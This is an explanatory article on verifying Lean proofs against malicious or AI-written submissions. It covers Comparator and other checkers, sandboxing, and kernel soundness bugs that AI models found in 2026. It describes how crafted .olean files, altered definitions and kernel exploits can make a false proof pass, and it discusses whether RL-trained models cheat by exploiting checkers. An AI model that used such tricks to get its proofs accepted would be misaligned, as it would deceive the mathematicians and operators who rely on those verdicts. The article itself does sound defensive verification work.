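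One process can run the author's code and produce a proof term, and a second process that has never run that code can check the term. This works because a proof term is data. The kernel computes with it, but nothing in the term can make the kernel open a file or start a program. In the discussion of Rute's altered plus sign, Niels Voss recalled a suggestion that people should think of Lean as a proof compiler instead of a proof checker. He added that in extreme cases the checking should happen on a separate, trusted machine.

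### From check marks to Comparator

The Lean Language Reference describes four checks, from weakest to strongest:

| Check | What it adds | What it still takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Blue double check marks, or a build without errors or warnings | Catches an unfinished proof of the theorem at hand and honest bugs in tactics | Honest library authors; no gaps or false axioms in earlier results |
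| `#print axioms` | Catches gaps and extra axioms in everything the theorem depends on | Honest library authors |
| `lean4checker --fresh` | Catches declarations that never passed the kernel | Well-formed .olean files, an uncompromised computer, and a statement whose meaning nobody has altered |
| Comparator | Catches altered statements and definitions, and keeps the author's code away from the verdict | A trusted challenge, a secure sandbox and a correct kernel |

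The first two are fine for everyday work, but a hostile file can fake both.

`lean4checker` runs after the build, as a new process. It reads the declarations and proofs in the .olean files and replays them through the kernel. With `--fresh`, the replay includes the imported libraries. Without it, a user can check a few modules and assume that the rest are correct, which is faster. The replay catches Limperg's false theorem and also bugs in Lean itself, such as one in how Lean tracks proofs it checks in parallel. Lean's developers recommend running the tool in a project's automated builds, partly to deter simple attacks.

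However, `lean4checker` has no information about what the file was supposed to prove. After the flaw in `apply?` came to light, many people said DeepSeek should have used `lean4checker`, but Rute replied that it would not have been enough. The theorems in question were missing from the compiled file, and the tool doesn't look for any particular theorem, so it would have replayed everything else and reported no errors. Rute's own theorem that 1 + 0 = 0 also passes, since its proof is valid for the altered plus sign.

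*SafeVerify* closes both gaps, which puts it between `lean4checker` and Comparator. It takes two .olean files: a target whose theorems have `sorry` in place of proofs, and a submission that should supply the proofs. It replays both, then checks that the submission contains every declaration in the target with the same name, kind (theorem or definition) and type. If the target contains a complete definition, the submission must define it the same way. *SafeVerify* then checks the submission's axioms. PutnamBench, a benchmark of university competition problems, has used it for some leaderboard submissions.

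By default, *SafeVerify* replays the two files but not their imports, so it would miss a false lemma planted in the compiled copy of Mathlib. It also leaves sandboxing the build to the user. Even with a good sandbox and a full replay, *SafeVerify* and `lean4checker` would still have one weakness, because both load the author's .olean file.

### Why opening a compiled file is dangerous

Lean maps an .olean file straight into memory, and the parts of a proof inside it refer to each other by memory address. The object for `f x`, for example, contains the addresses of the objects for `f` and `x`. A program that reads the proof follows these addresses, and Lean doesn't check beforehand that each one leads to a valid object. This makes loading very fast, which matters for a library as large as Mathlib.

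Lean writes correct addresses, but a metaprogram can overwrite the file with any bytes its author chooses. The manual gives invalid addresses and invalid text data as examples. A bad address can make the checker treat unrelated memory as part of a proof. The checker will often just crash, but a skilled attacker might be able to take control of it before the kernel has examined any declarations. The attacker could then make the checker print any verdict, even though it never ran the author's Lean code.

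In October 2025, in the discussion Rute opened about the new verifier, Henrik Böving explained that he had designed it to resist attacks of this kind, some of which were then only theoretical. Comparator's main defence is that it never loads the solution's .olean file. A separate program, `lean4export`, loads the file in a sandbox and prints the declarations as text, with one small record per line. Records refer to earlier records by number instead of memory address, so a program that reads the text can check each number before using it.

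`lean4export` still has to open the dangerous file, which an attacker might use to take over the program. The attacker would then control only the text that `lean4export` prints. Comparator would still compare the statement in that text with the challenge, check the axioms and run the kernel on the proof. The attacker could pass those checks by making `lean4export` print a valid proof of the right statement, but then the theorem would be proved.

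### How Comparator reaches a verdict

Rute had called for an official tool in May 2025, arguing that any failure in it should be as shocking as a kernel bug. The Lean FRO built Comparator for the AIMO competitions, in which language models solve olympiad problems. The operator writes the challenge and a configuration file that lists the theorems to prove and the axioms allowed. According to Lean's documentation for the original version, Comparator then takes these steps:

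1. Lake builds the challenge in a sandbox, where the build can read the whole file system but can write only to `/dev` and the project's `.lake` folder.
2. `lean4export` turns the compiled challenge into text, in a sandbox that can write only to `/dev`.
3. Comparator builds and exports the solution in the same way.
4. It compares the statement of each listed theorem in the two exports, along with every definition the statement uses, directly or through other definitions.
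5. It checks that the solution's proofs use only the permitted axioms.
6. It replays the solution through Lean's kernel.

Comparator exports the challenge before any of the solution's code runs, so that code can't change the statement by overwriting a compiled file. The code can still tamper with the compiled libraries in `.lake`, but whatever the proof takes from them goes into the solution's export. Comparator compares the relevant definitions in that export, and the kernel rechecks the proofs.

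The comparison always includes some definitions from Lean's core library, even if the statement doesn't mention them. The kernel treats these specially. For example, it has its own fast arithmetic for natural numbers, which is only correct if the numbers have their standard definition. Joseph Myers asked in 2025 whether a solution could supply an altered core library. Böving thought it unlikely to work, but agreed that a change might go undetected if it affected a part that the challenge never used. Comparing all the special definitions every time prevents this, and requires both files to import the standard core library.

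Comparator runs the replay in its own process rather than a separate one. Its developers consider this safe because only data remains at that point. The worst outcome they foresee is a flaw that makes the kernel accept a bad proof, which running the kernel in a separate process would not prevent.

The axiom check normally rules out native evaluation. External checkers can't repeat a native evaluation because they have no access to Lean's compiler. The *SafeVerify* documentation suggests using ReplaceNativeDecide, a tool that replaces uses of `native_decide` with explicit proofs that a kernel can check.

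Böving reported that this process took 20 seconds on one processor core for a recent solution to an Erdős problem (one of the many posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős), with Mathlib's compiled files already downloaded. The checking logic was only 176 lines long, and most of the time went on building, exporting and reading the files.

Kevin Buzzard, who had feared it would take an hour, found 20 seconds acceptable for a final check. Böving thought it too slow for training AI. Jannis Limperg had already explained that speed matters in reinforcement learning because expensive processors sit idle while the checker scores each batch of proofs. Böving knew he could speed it up by exporting theorems from trusted libraries as axioms, so that the kernel could skip their proofs. He didn't want to add this as a fast mode, because "it passed the official checker" would then have more than one meaning.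 Voss asked that any fast version at least have a different name.

### One challenge and two solutions

Suppose the challenge defines a function `either`, which returns true if at least one of its two arguments is true, and asks for a proof that `either b b` equals `b`:

```lean
-- Challenge.lean
def either (a b : Bool) : Bool :=
  match a with
  | true  => true
  | false => b

theorem either_self (b : Bool) : either b b = b := sorry
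```

The configuration file names the theorem and permits the three standard axioms:

```json
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["either_self"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"]
}
```

An honest solution repeats the definition and supplies the proof:

```lean
-- Solution.lean
def either (a b : Bool) : Bool :=
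  match a with
  | true  => true
  | false => b

theorem either_self (b : Bool) : either b b = b := by
  cases b <;> rfl
```

The tactic `cases b` splits the proof into a case for false and a case for true, and `rfl` proves each by evaluation. Comparator finds the same statement and the same `either` in both exports, and finds no axioms. It accepts the theorem once the kernel has checked the proof. The solution could contain any number of extra definitions, lemmas and tactics, because Comparator compares only what the statement uses.

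Here is a solution that cheats:

```lean
-- Solution.lean
def either (_ b : Bool) : Bool := b

theorem either_self (b : Bool) : either b b = b := rfl
```

This `either` ignores its first argument and returns the second. The theorem's text is unchanged, but its proof no longer needs a case split. The build succeeds, the axiom listing is empty, and `lean4checker` reports no errors, since the proof is valid. Comparator also checks the definition of `either`, and rejects the solution because that definition differs from the one in the challenge.

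It catches Rute's altered plus sign in the same way. In a proof term, the plus sign comes with an explicit reference to the rule that defines it. That reference leads to ordinary addition in the challenge and to multiplication in the solution, even though Lean displays both statements as 1 + 0 = 0.

The comparison is strict enough to reject honest work. A solver might write `either` as `if a then true else b`, which gives the same result for every input but produces a different term. Myers noted a subtler case, where changing a file's imports makes Lean choose a different but equivalent rule for a symbol. Solvers can avoid most of these rejections by copying the challenge's imports and definitions exactly and adding their own material after them.

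### What the operator has to arrange

The Lean Language Reference lists seven conditions that Comparator's verdict depends on but that Comparator can't check. Among other things, at least one of the kernels used must correctly reject a bad proof, the sandbox program must be available, and the person running Comparator must not have administrator rights. The solution also must not exploit an unknown flaw in the computer's other software or its hardware.

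The other conditions concern the project folder. The operator must trust the challenge and everything it imports, as well as the Lake configuration, the manifest and the dependencies these require. The configuration tells Lake where to find the module called `Challenge`, so a solver who controlled it could point Lake at an easier problem. Someone who receives a complete project from an AI agent should therefore copy only the solution's source files into their own project folder.

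The last condition is that no `.lake` folder is left over from an earlier build. The original documentation made the broader assumption that nobody had compiled the solution there before, because the solution's code might have rewritten the challenge. Boris Alexeev, who uses AI to work on Erdős problems, replied to Rute (2025) in *Does anyone use Comparator?* that this didn't match how he worked, since he often spends a long time on parts of a solution and has usually compiled it many times before it is finished.

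Chris Henson suggested deleting `.lake` or running Comparator on a fresh copy of the project. Deleting `.lake` removes compiled files that the solution may have altered, but not a rewritten `Challenge.lean` or a tampered copy of Lean. Using a fresh copy on a machine that has never built the solution avoids all three problems, provided the challenge comes from somewhere the solver couldn't change. Alexeev can then compile as often as he likes on his own computer and run Comparator on another.

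In December 2025, Rute thought people should use Comparator even if they broke this rule, because it would still be the best checker available. He believed the attack that the rule guards against was beyond AI at the time and almost all Lean users. This argument gets weaker as models improve, and it is more convincing for someone like Alexeev, who knows how the solution was produced, than for a service that accepts files from strangers.

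The original documentation lists two exceptions. Operators may download Mathlib's compiled files before the run if they trust the source. They may also supply a complete `.lake` folder built elsewhere, such as in a virtual machine. In that case, Comparator doesn't rebuild the solution, so the verdict no longer depends on the build sandbox.

The challenge may be the hardest part to obtain. A benchmark has one for every problem, but many AI-written proofs come without one, and Rute expected that people would often have to extract it from the finished solution. Böving called generating it automatically from an untrusted source an easy trap, because everything Comparator does depends on the challenge being right. Rute's alternative is for someone to restate the theorem independently and then use the existing solution to prove the new statement. This works well when the theorem is easy to state,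 but it is much harder when the result rests on pages of new definitions, because a person would have to read them all.

### When the challenge leaves a definition open

Some problems require an answer as well as a proof, so the challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in. The first version of Comparator rejected such problems because filling in the definition changed it. The operator can now list these open definitions in the configuration file. Comparator checks that each has the right name and type and uses no forbidden axioms, but lets the solver choose its content.

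This is harmless if the theorem specifies what counts as a good answer. In one example from the documentation, the solver has to define a number and prove that it is greater than 37. The number 38 or any larger number will do.

The documentation's other example is a challenge that asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false. With shorter names, it looks like this:

```lean
def Answer : Prop := sorry

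theorem answer_correct : RiemannHypothesis ↔ Answer := sorry
```

The solver should define `Answer` as `True` or `False` and then prove that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to it. But a solver can also write this:

```lean
def Answer : Prop := RiemannHypothesis

theorem answer_correct : RiemannHypothesis ↔ Answer := Iff.rfl
```

`Iff.rfl` proves that any statement is equivalent to itself. Comparator accepts the solution, even though it only repeats the question, because `Answer` has the right type, the proof is valid and there are no extra axioms. Lean's developers therefore say that solutions to such challenges always need a further check, possibly by a person.

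Since Alpöge's proof, an honest solver can define `Answer` as `True`. Comparator still cannot determine that `True` is an answer and `RiemannHypothesis` is not, because both are propositions.

Whoever writes the challenge can often avoid the problem. For a yes-or-no question, they can write one challenge stating the conjecture and another stating its negation, and accept a solution to either. If the answer has a standard form, such as a number, they can put it in the challenge and ask only for the proof. Myers gave the example of Problem 4 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where neither method works because solvers can express the correct answer in many legitimate ways. A person then has to decide whether a formula answers the question or merely restates it.

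*SafeVerify* also allows open definitions, but is less strict about which ones a solver may change. It treats a definition as open if it depends on `sorry`, even indirectly, so if a finished function calls an unfinished one, the solver may rewrite both. In Comparator, the operator names each open definition, and each must consist only of `sorry`.

### Comparator as part of Lean

The original Comparator was hard to set up. It needed landrun and a copy of `lean4export` that matched the project's version of Lean. James E Hanson, a participant in the discussion that Rute started, spent a day on error messages, even with a two-line example from Böving, and got it to work only by going back to an older Lean release. Alexeev was using his own script, which he called easily exploitable. Thomas Zhu said his team had not used Comparator or *SafeVerify* for Seed-Prover, an AI system that writes Lean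 proofs. Instead, they had looked for errors, gaps and extra axioms, and compared the final theorem's type with the original.

Lean 4.35.0 removed most of these obstacles. In October, de Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that this release includes four additional kernels and a `lake check` command. According to Palomar, the registry of formalisations, the bundled version of Comparator dates from the second release candidate of 4.35.0. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) release notes from September 14 list neither `lake check` nor Comparator among the changes to Lake.

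Users now start Comparator with `lake comparator`. Lean includes a matching export program, `leanexport`, so the version conflict that held up Hanson should no longer arise. The sandbox uses bubblewrap instead of landrun and hides home directories, whereas the old one let the solution read the whole file system. Only the step that fetches dependencies has network access.

The sandbox still works only on Linux. The `--inadvisably-no-sandbox` option lets the command run on other systems, but the Lean Language Reference warns that the result is then not trustworthy. The option is for experts who isolate the process in some other way.

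Someone who has built a solution in a virtual machine can also export it there, copy out the text and judge it on a Linux computer that has never run the solution:

```sh
lake comparator --paranoid --config=comparator.json \
  --challenge-from-export=challenge.ndjson \
  --solution-from-export=solution.ndjson
```

The challenge must be exported on a clean machine, but the solution's export can come from anywhere because Comparator checks the exported text as it is, without connecting it to any source file. The command returns 0 if it accepts the solution, 1 if it rejects it and 2 if it can't reach a verdict. A service that checks many proofs should treat 1 and 2 differently, since a failure such as a missing sandbox program doesn't show whether the proof is valid.

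With `--paranoid`, every checker that comes with Lean has to accept the solution:

- Lean's official kernel.
- `leanchecker-paranoid`, a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory instead of risking a wrong answer.
- nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust.
- lean4lean, an independent checker written in Lean, whose authors have verified part of it.
- con-leche, written in Lean, with a machine-checked proof that its rules are consistent, provided set theory is.
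- con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche, with a proof that it follows the same algorithm.

The manual says to use this option whenever a solution may be malicious. Separating the build from the proof check doesn't protect against a kernel that implements the logic incorrectly. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) release notes describe bugs that affected Comparator unless the operator also used external checkers.

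`lake check` is for projects without a challenge. It builds and exports the project in the same sandbox, replays it through the kernel and fails if it finds a non-standard axiom. It doesn't compare the theorems with anything, so Rute's proof that 1 + 0 = 0 would pass.

The November 20 checks on the Riemann hypothesis proof show how the separate steps work on a very large library. Sutherland compiled every module and replayed each through Lean's kernel. He compared the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies, byte for byte, which would have exposed a planted lemma. He then gave the exported proof to nanoda and con-leche. Both accepted it, nanoda in just under 28 minutes. Con-leche, which has its own version of Comparator's statement comparison, also confirmed that the library's five main theorems matched the challenge. The export of the challenge was identical to one that another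 project had published, so tampering on Sutherland's machine would have gone unnoticed only if it had happened in both places. `lake comparator` itself was still running when he last updated the page that evening.

Few AI-written proofs are checked this carefully. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, readers need to run some tests on AI-generated code before they can rely on it. As of November 12, nobody had run such tests systematically for OpenAI's papers.

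## Whether a crafted proof can deceive the checker itself

Comparator keeps the author's code from affecting the verdict, but it still has to pass the author's proof to a kernel. If that kernel has a soundness bug, someone may be able to write an invalid proof that it accepts. A sandbox can't prevent this, because the proof has to leave the sandbox to be checked.

Until 2026, Lean users had little reason to worry about proofs crafted to deceive the checker. Nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel during Lean 3's entire release history. The kernel was small and several experts knew it well, so an attacker would have had to find a bug they had all missed. On this reasoning, an isolated build followed by a replay is enough.

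The opposing view is that a long enough search will find a flaw in any single checker, and that AI models make long searches easy. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, predicted more such flaws after one became public in July 2026. He wrote that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". Brossard (2026) relayed the remark to a security mailing list in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*.

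### The Collatz "disproof"

Patrick Hulin found the first of that summer's bugs with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to the Lean Language Reference, the developers fixed it in Lean 4.32.1 on July 22. The kernel is supposed to reject any declaration that contains a free variable, a placeholder left over from an unfinished context. It rejected definitions and theorems that contained one, but not opaque declarations, whose contents later proofs cannot unfold. Only a metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, so it did not affect people who used Comparator.

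The next bug let Lean's kernel accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The nearly century-old conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise triple it and add one. Ramana Kumar published the disproof on July 25, having produced it with AI assistance. It had no `sorry` and no extra axioms. A week-old version of nanoda, the main external checker, also accepted it.

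The developers explained the flaw in a postmortem, which skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes at length. It concerns inductive types, which an author defines by listing every way to make a value. This harmless example has the relevant structure:

```lean
structure Tagged (label : Nat) (α : Type) where
  value : α

inductive Tree where
  | leaf : Tree
  | node : Tagged 3 Tree → Tree
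```

`Tree` is a nested inductive type because its own definition uses it inside another type, `Tagged`. `Tagged` takes two parameters, but its only field uses just the second. The first, here the label 3, has no effect on the contents and is called a phantom parameter.

To process `Tree`, the kernel replaces `Tagged 3 Tree` with an auxiliary type that has one field, a `Tree`. The auxiliary type omits the label `3`, which the kernel never checked. An attacker could therefore replace the label with an ill-typed term and use that to prove `False`, from which every other statement follows.

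Ordinary source code could not trigger the bug, because Lean's elaborator checks the label before the declaration reaches the kernel. A metaprogram can skip that check and send the declaration directly to the kernel. The export then preserves the bad declaration, which is why Comparator accepted it.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it on July 28, three days after the disproof became public. The developers pushed a fix an hour later and released it the same day, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) release notes.

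Brossard used the bug to prove that 0 = 1 in Lean 4.31.0, and Lean's `leanchecker` tool accepted the proof on replay. He requested a CVE, a public identifier for tracking a known vulnerability, and pointed out that Lean had no security policy file and no private channel for reports on GitHub. In his August 2 advisory, he wrote that no stable release had the fix and told users to install a nightly build, but Lean 4.32.2 had been released five days earlier.

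Lean 4.33.0 followed on August 10 with a dozen kernel changes, including the two July fixes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) release notes describe five of the twelve as fixing soundness bugs and a sixth as possibly fixing one. Only two of these bugs affected Comparator's users. One was the Collatz bug, and in the other the kernel failed to recognise that certain expressions might stand for `Prop`, the type of all propositions.

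This record partly supports both sides. Isolating the build made most of the bugs harmless, as its supporters would expect, but two bugs survived the export, and an attacker needs only one.

### Two more kernel bugs, found by OpenAI's models

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to prove `False`, found with the company's internal models. Two were in the kernel. The fixes first appeared in a stable release on August 21, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) release notes, which don't include the date of Selsam's report. All three bugs need a deliberately constructed input, so they matter mainly to someone checking a stranger's proof.

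The first bug was in the kernel's test for whether two terms are equal by definition. The test is sound but incomplete, so it sometimes fails to recognise equal terms. For example, it might confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, but not that A equals C.

To save time, the kernel cached successful equality tests by grouping terms it had found equal. After the first two tests succeeded, A and C were in the same group, so the kernel now accepted them as equal when it would otherwise have rejected them. A crafted input used this inconsistency to build a faulty recursor, the rule that the kernel generates for reasoning by cases and induction on a type. The recursor's type did not match its computation rule, and the input used that mismatch to derive `False`.

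An OpenAI agent later wrote two different exploits for this bug, and nanoda rejected both. The developers fixed the bug by storing each pair of terms separately.

The second bug concerned Lean's restriction on extracting data from proofs. Lean needs this restriction because it treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. If one proof contained the number 0 and another proof of the same proposition contained 1, extracting the numbers would show that 0 = 1.

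Before allowing an extraction, the kernel checks whether the term is a proof. When it could not simplify the type enough to determine this, it assumed the term was not a proof and skipped the safeguard. nanoda also accepted the resulting bogus proof, but Lean's developers believe that lean4lean does not have the bug. The first fix was incomplete because another part of the kernel had its own copy of the faulty test.

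Lean's developers also added general defences. The kernel now checks the recursors it generates, which it previously used without checking. It also does not compute numbers that take up more than 128 MB unless the user raises the limit.

### Bugs outside the kernel

Selsam's third bug was in Lean's runtime system, which manages memory for Lean programs and for the official kernel. The runtime counts the references to each object and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. It stored the count in 32 bits, so on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could make the count overflow and cause the runtime to free memory the kernel was still using. The attacker could turn this into a proof of `False`, even though the kernel's logical rules were correct.

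nanoda doesn't use this runtime and was unaffected. lean4lean does use it, so it gives much less reassurance about a bug of this kind.

The official kernel also relies on GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers. Versions of GMP before 6.3.0 have bugs that can make Lean produce wrong results in rare cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases had been using version 6.1.2. Lean now requires 6.3.0. A checker that doesn't use GMP would catch such an error.

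Gopinathan had already found a flaw in the runtime that spring. He describes it in kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a file-compression library in Lean, and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude would not give up on code it knew to be verified, and asked it to look for security bugs. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed unusual inputs to other software until something breaks. After about 19 hours and more than 105 million runs, it had found two bugs:

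- The runtime could reserve far too little memory for an array and then write past the end of it. This affected every version of Lean 4 at the time.
- The part of lean-zip that reads archive files could crash on a malformed file. Nobody had proved anything about that part.

Claude found no memory errors in the verified code. This is strong evidence that verification works where people apply it, but the proofs could not protect the program from errors in the runtime. Gopinathan did not use the runtime bug to forge a proof, but Selsam's bug later confirmed that a runtime error can make such a forgery possible.

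Compiler bugs have a different effect, as Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows. The security company used a compiler bug to get Lean to put its blue check marks next to a "proof" of the theorem only a few lines long. Anthropic's formal proof takes up 13 million lines of Lean. The company found the bug while trying out a code-review method with GPT-5.6.

The bug was in a function that extracts part of a string. For a position far beyond the end of the string, the function's logical definition returned an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. Ordinary and native evaluation could therefore prove contradictory results. A Lean developer proposed a fix for the underlying memory error about 90 minutes after the report, but the mismatch took five days to resolve.

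The kernel worked correctly, and `#print axioms` listed the extra axiom that `native_decide` had added. Anyone who permits only the three standard axioms would have rejected the proof. An axiom check does not expose the Collatz disproof or Selsam's exploits, because it only lists the axioms a proof depends on and cannot detect a kernel mistake.

### How much a second checker adds

The usual defense against kernel bugs is to run several checkers. The Lean Language Reference recommended this before the July bugs, describing Comparator combined with external checkers as the gold standard, but many users probably ran just one. The sample configuration for the original Comparator (reproduced on Reservoir, Lean's package index) has nanoda switched off, so anyone who copied it would have accepted the Collatz disproof.

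How much a second checker helps depends on how likely it is to fail when the first one does:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first does)

Suppose, for illustration, that on any given day an attacker has a one in ten chance of knowing a usable bug in a particular checker. If the bugs in different checkers are unrelated, the chance of knowing one in each of two checkers is one in a hundred, and for three checkers it is one in a thousand. Running more copies of the same checker leaves the chance at one in ten, because they all have the same bugs.

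The bugs of 2026 show how far real checkers are from either extreme. A dash means that the developers' accounts give no result.

| Bug in Lean | Fixed in | Found by | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free variable in an opaque declaration | 4.32.1 | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – |
| Unchecked phantom parameter (Collatz) | 4.32.2 | Kumar, with AI assistance | Older version fooled by a separate bug | Has the same bug |
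| Equality test that depends on earlier tests | 4.33.1 | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Not fooled | – |
| Data extracted from a proof | 4.33.1 | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Fooled | Believed unaffected |
| Overflowing reference count | 4.33.1 | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Unaffected | Uses the same runtime |

lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its treatment of inductive types is a port of the official kernel's. On this part of the logic, running both was little better than running one of them twice.

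nanoda's author, Chris Bailey, wrote it separately in a different language, and nanoda did check the label that Lean's kernel ignored. The version that accepted the disproof failed for another reason. When a term took a field out of a structure, nanoda didn't confirm that the term named the right structure.

An attacker who knows a bug in each checker still needs a single false step that both accept. Two separate false steps would fail because each checker has to accept the whole file. Lean's kernel would reject the step meant for nanoda, and nanoda would reject the other. The Collatz bug made it unusually easy to fool both, since Lean's kernel accepted anything in place of the label. The disproof put an expression there that the older version of nanoda wrongly accepted.

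Brossard concluded that independent rechecking had not been enough to protect against this flaw. Lean's developers concluded that rechecking still works, because the attack required a different bug in each checker, but that users need current versions of both. The developers are right about the Collatz case, because an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the disproof. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's bug, and a fix was available a week before anyone reported Lean's.

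Selsam's second bug is harder to reconcile with the developers' argument, because the exploit also worked on nanoda. Nanoda had the same mistake as the official kernel, even though it has a different author and is written in a different programming language. One likely reason is that Lean has no complete written specification of its logic, so anyone who writes a new checker has to consult the official kernel on difficult cases and may copy its mistakes.

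Attackers' tools may also be less independent than the checkers. Kumar believes it was a coincidence that the two bugs in the Collatz disproof came to light within about a week of each other, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner suggested instead that models had just become good enough to find the bug. If so, one new model could find bugs in several checkers in the same week, even if they share no code.

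The developers have responded by encouraging many more checkers. According to slides from Lean (2026), disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. The Lean Kernel Arena runs 36 checkers on the same tests, including some written in COBOL, TeX and x86-64 assembly. Nine of the checkers accept at least one of the 97 invalid proofs in the tests, while the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean reject them all.

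A checker that passes all of these tests may still be open to deception, since the tests cover only mistakes that someone has thought of. They are useful for catching mistakes that a new checker's author might easily make. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* checks for one such mistake. An exported file includes the computation rules for each inductive type, and a checker should derive these rules itself and compare them with the ones in the file. A faulty checker might instead compare the imported rules with themselves, and would then accept any rules the attacker wrote.

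### What belongs in a kernel

Lawrence Paulson, Isabelle's original author, responded to the Collatz case in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic. He said he was not gloating, because people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and for all he knew someone would find a "new and monstrous" one the next day.

A mistake in the code that handles inductive types is a greater risk to soundness in Lean than in Isabelle. Isabelle's kernel has no built-in rules for these types. When a user defines one, code outside the kernel constructs it from simpler things and proves the properties it needs. The kernel checks each step, so a mistake in that code normally leads to a failed proof. Lean's kernel processes inductive types directly and generates their recursors itself, so a mistake there can make a false theorem pass.

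Lean's small kernel was a good reason to trust it, but the kernel also grew between versions 3 and 4. To make it faster, the developers added arithmetic on very large numbers, nested inductive types, and a direct way to take a field out of a structure. In 2026, the Collatz bug appeared in nested types, Selsam's second bug involved taking out a field, and the GMP errors affected arithmetic.

Breitner's lean-inductive-models is a step towards Isabelle's approach. It translates Lean's inductive types into simpler forms, which a checker for a simpler logic can then verify. It rejects both of the OpenAI agent's exploits. In the Lean Kernel Arena, it takes about 36 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, only slightly longer than the official kernel, which takes about 34.

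### Checkers with proofs of their own

Another approach is to prove the checker correct. Breitner writes that this was always the real fix, and he wrote con-leche for that purpose. The proofs for lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron differ in what they cover.

Mario Carneiro and others are still verifying lean4lean, and their work has already exposed one soundness bug. The Collatz bug in lean4lean involved nested inductive types, which are among the last parts they have yet to formalise. Partial verification therefore doesn't protect against an attacker who can target the unverified parts.

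The consistency proof for con-leche is a much stronger guarantee than any number of tests, because it covers proofs that nobody has thought of yet. It has to assume that set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that Lean's logic cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. But con-leche is a Lean program, so it still depends on Lean's compiler and runtime to carry out the algorithm correctly, and Selsam's reference-count bug was in that runtime.

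con-ron's proof ties it to con-leche's algorithm, so it cannot serve as an independent check on that algorithm. But con-ron doesn't use Lean's runtime, so it can catch errors in that runtime that would affect con-leche.

The con-leche proof also needs checking, and an ordinary Lean kernel can do that. This is less circular than it seems, because unrelated checkers can repeat the check. The Lean Kernel Arena includes an export of con-leche among its largest tests, and both the official kernel and nanoda accept it.

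The verified checkers con-leche and con-ron each decline to judge six of the Arena's 150 valid proofs and three of the 97 invalid ones. Declining is safe, but Comparator's `--paranoid` option requires every checker to accept, so a valid proof could fail because it uses a feature that one of them doesn't support. Both use less processor time than the official kernel to check Mathlib, with con-leche taking about half as much and con-ron less than a third.

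The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a demanding early test. Both con-leche and con-ron accepted it, as did several independent checkers that outside programmers wrote in various languages. Sutherland also ran lean4lean on each of the library's compiled modules, and it rejected none. A flaw in the proof would have to get past both con-leche's verified rules and the other checkers.

### A bet on the next false proof

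*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* is a debate between Max, who has worked with formal methods for about eight years, and Thomas, who reviews metaprograms at the Mathlib Initiative. They bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-written proof will pass Comparator within a year and then survive at least 48 hours of discussion by experienced Lean users. Either a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement counts as a flaw.

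The Collatz disproof would not have met these conditions. Kumar published it partly to promote his company, which uses a verified checker called Candle that he helped write. Anyone who reviewed his proof could see the cheat, and so could Claude.

Max is betting that a better-hidden one will appear. Companies are training models to write Lean proofs, and reinforcement learning often produces models that cheat. He wonders whether OpenAI's models found some of their bugs while trying to cheat in training. The *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) release notes in the Lean Language Reference attribute all three to adversarial testing, which suggests someone was looking for them on purpose. Breitner writes that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to.

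Thomas agrees that there will be more soundness bugs and that models will exploit them, but thinks people will notice in time. Experts can safely load the exported declarations into a clean copy of Lean and examine them in as many ways as they like, and Thomas doubts that a forged proof would look normal in every examination. The bad declaration in the Collatz disproof failed a very simple test, because Lean's elaborator rejects it when it is written as ordinary source code, before it reaches the kernel.

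Thomas has the stronger case when experts have a reason to examine a proof, but he worries about a small exploit inside a very large file. Nobody could read all 17 million lines of a library like Alpöge's in 48 hours. But a program could write out every declaration as source code and list those that Lean rejects, which would give the experts somewhere to start.

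## How much protection AI-written proofs need in practice

Lean's official advice is ambiguous. The Lean Language Reference says users should need the full check with Comparator only in "high risk scenarios", such as proof marketplaces, competitions with large rewards, and unaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its users don't share). But the same chapter recommends Comparator whenever a proof might be malicious, and it counts all unreviewed AI output as potentially malicious. A mathematician who has asked a chatbot for a lemma could conclude from the examples that the blue check marks are enough, or from the definition of "malicious" that the lemma needs a sandbox, an export and several kernels.

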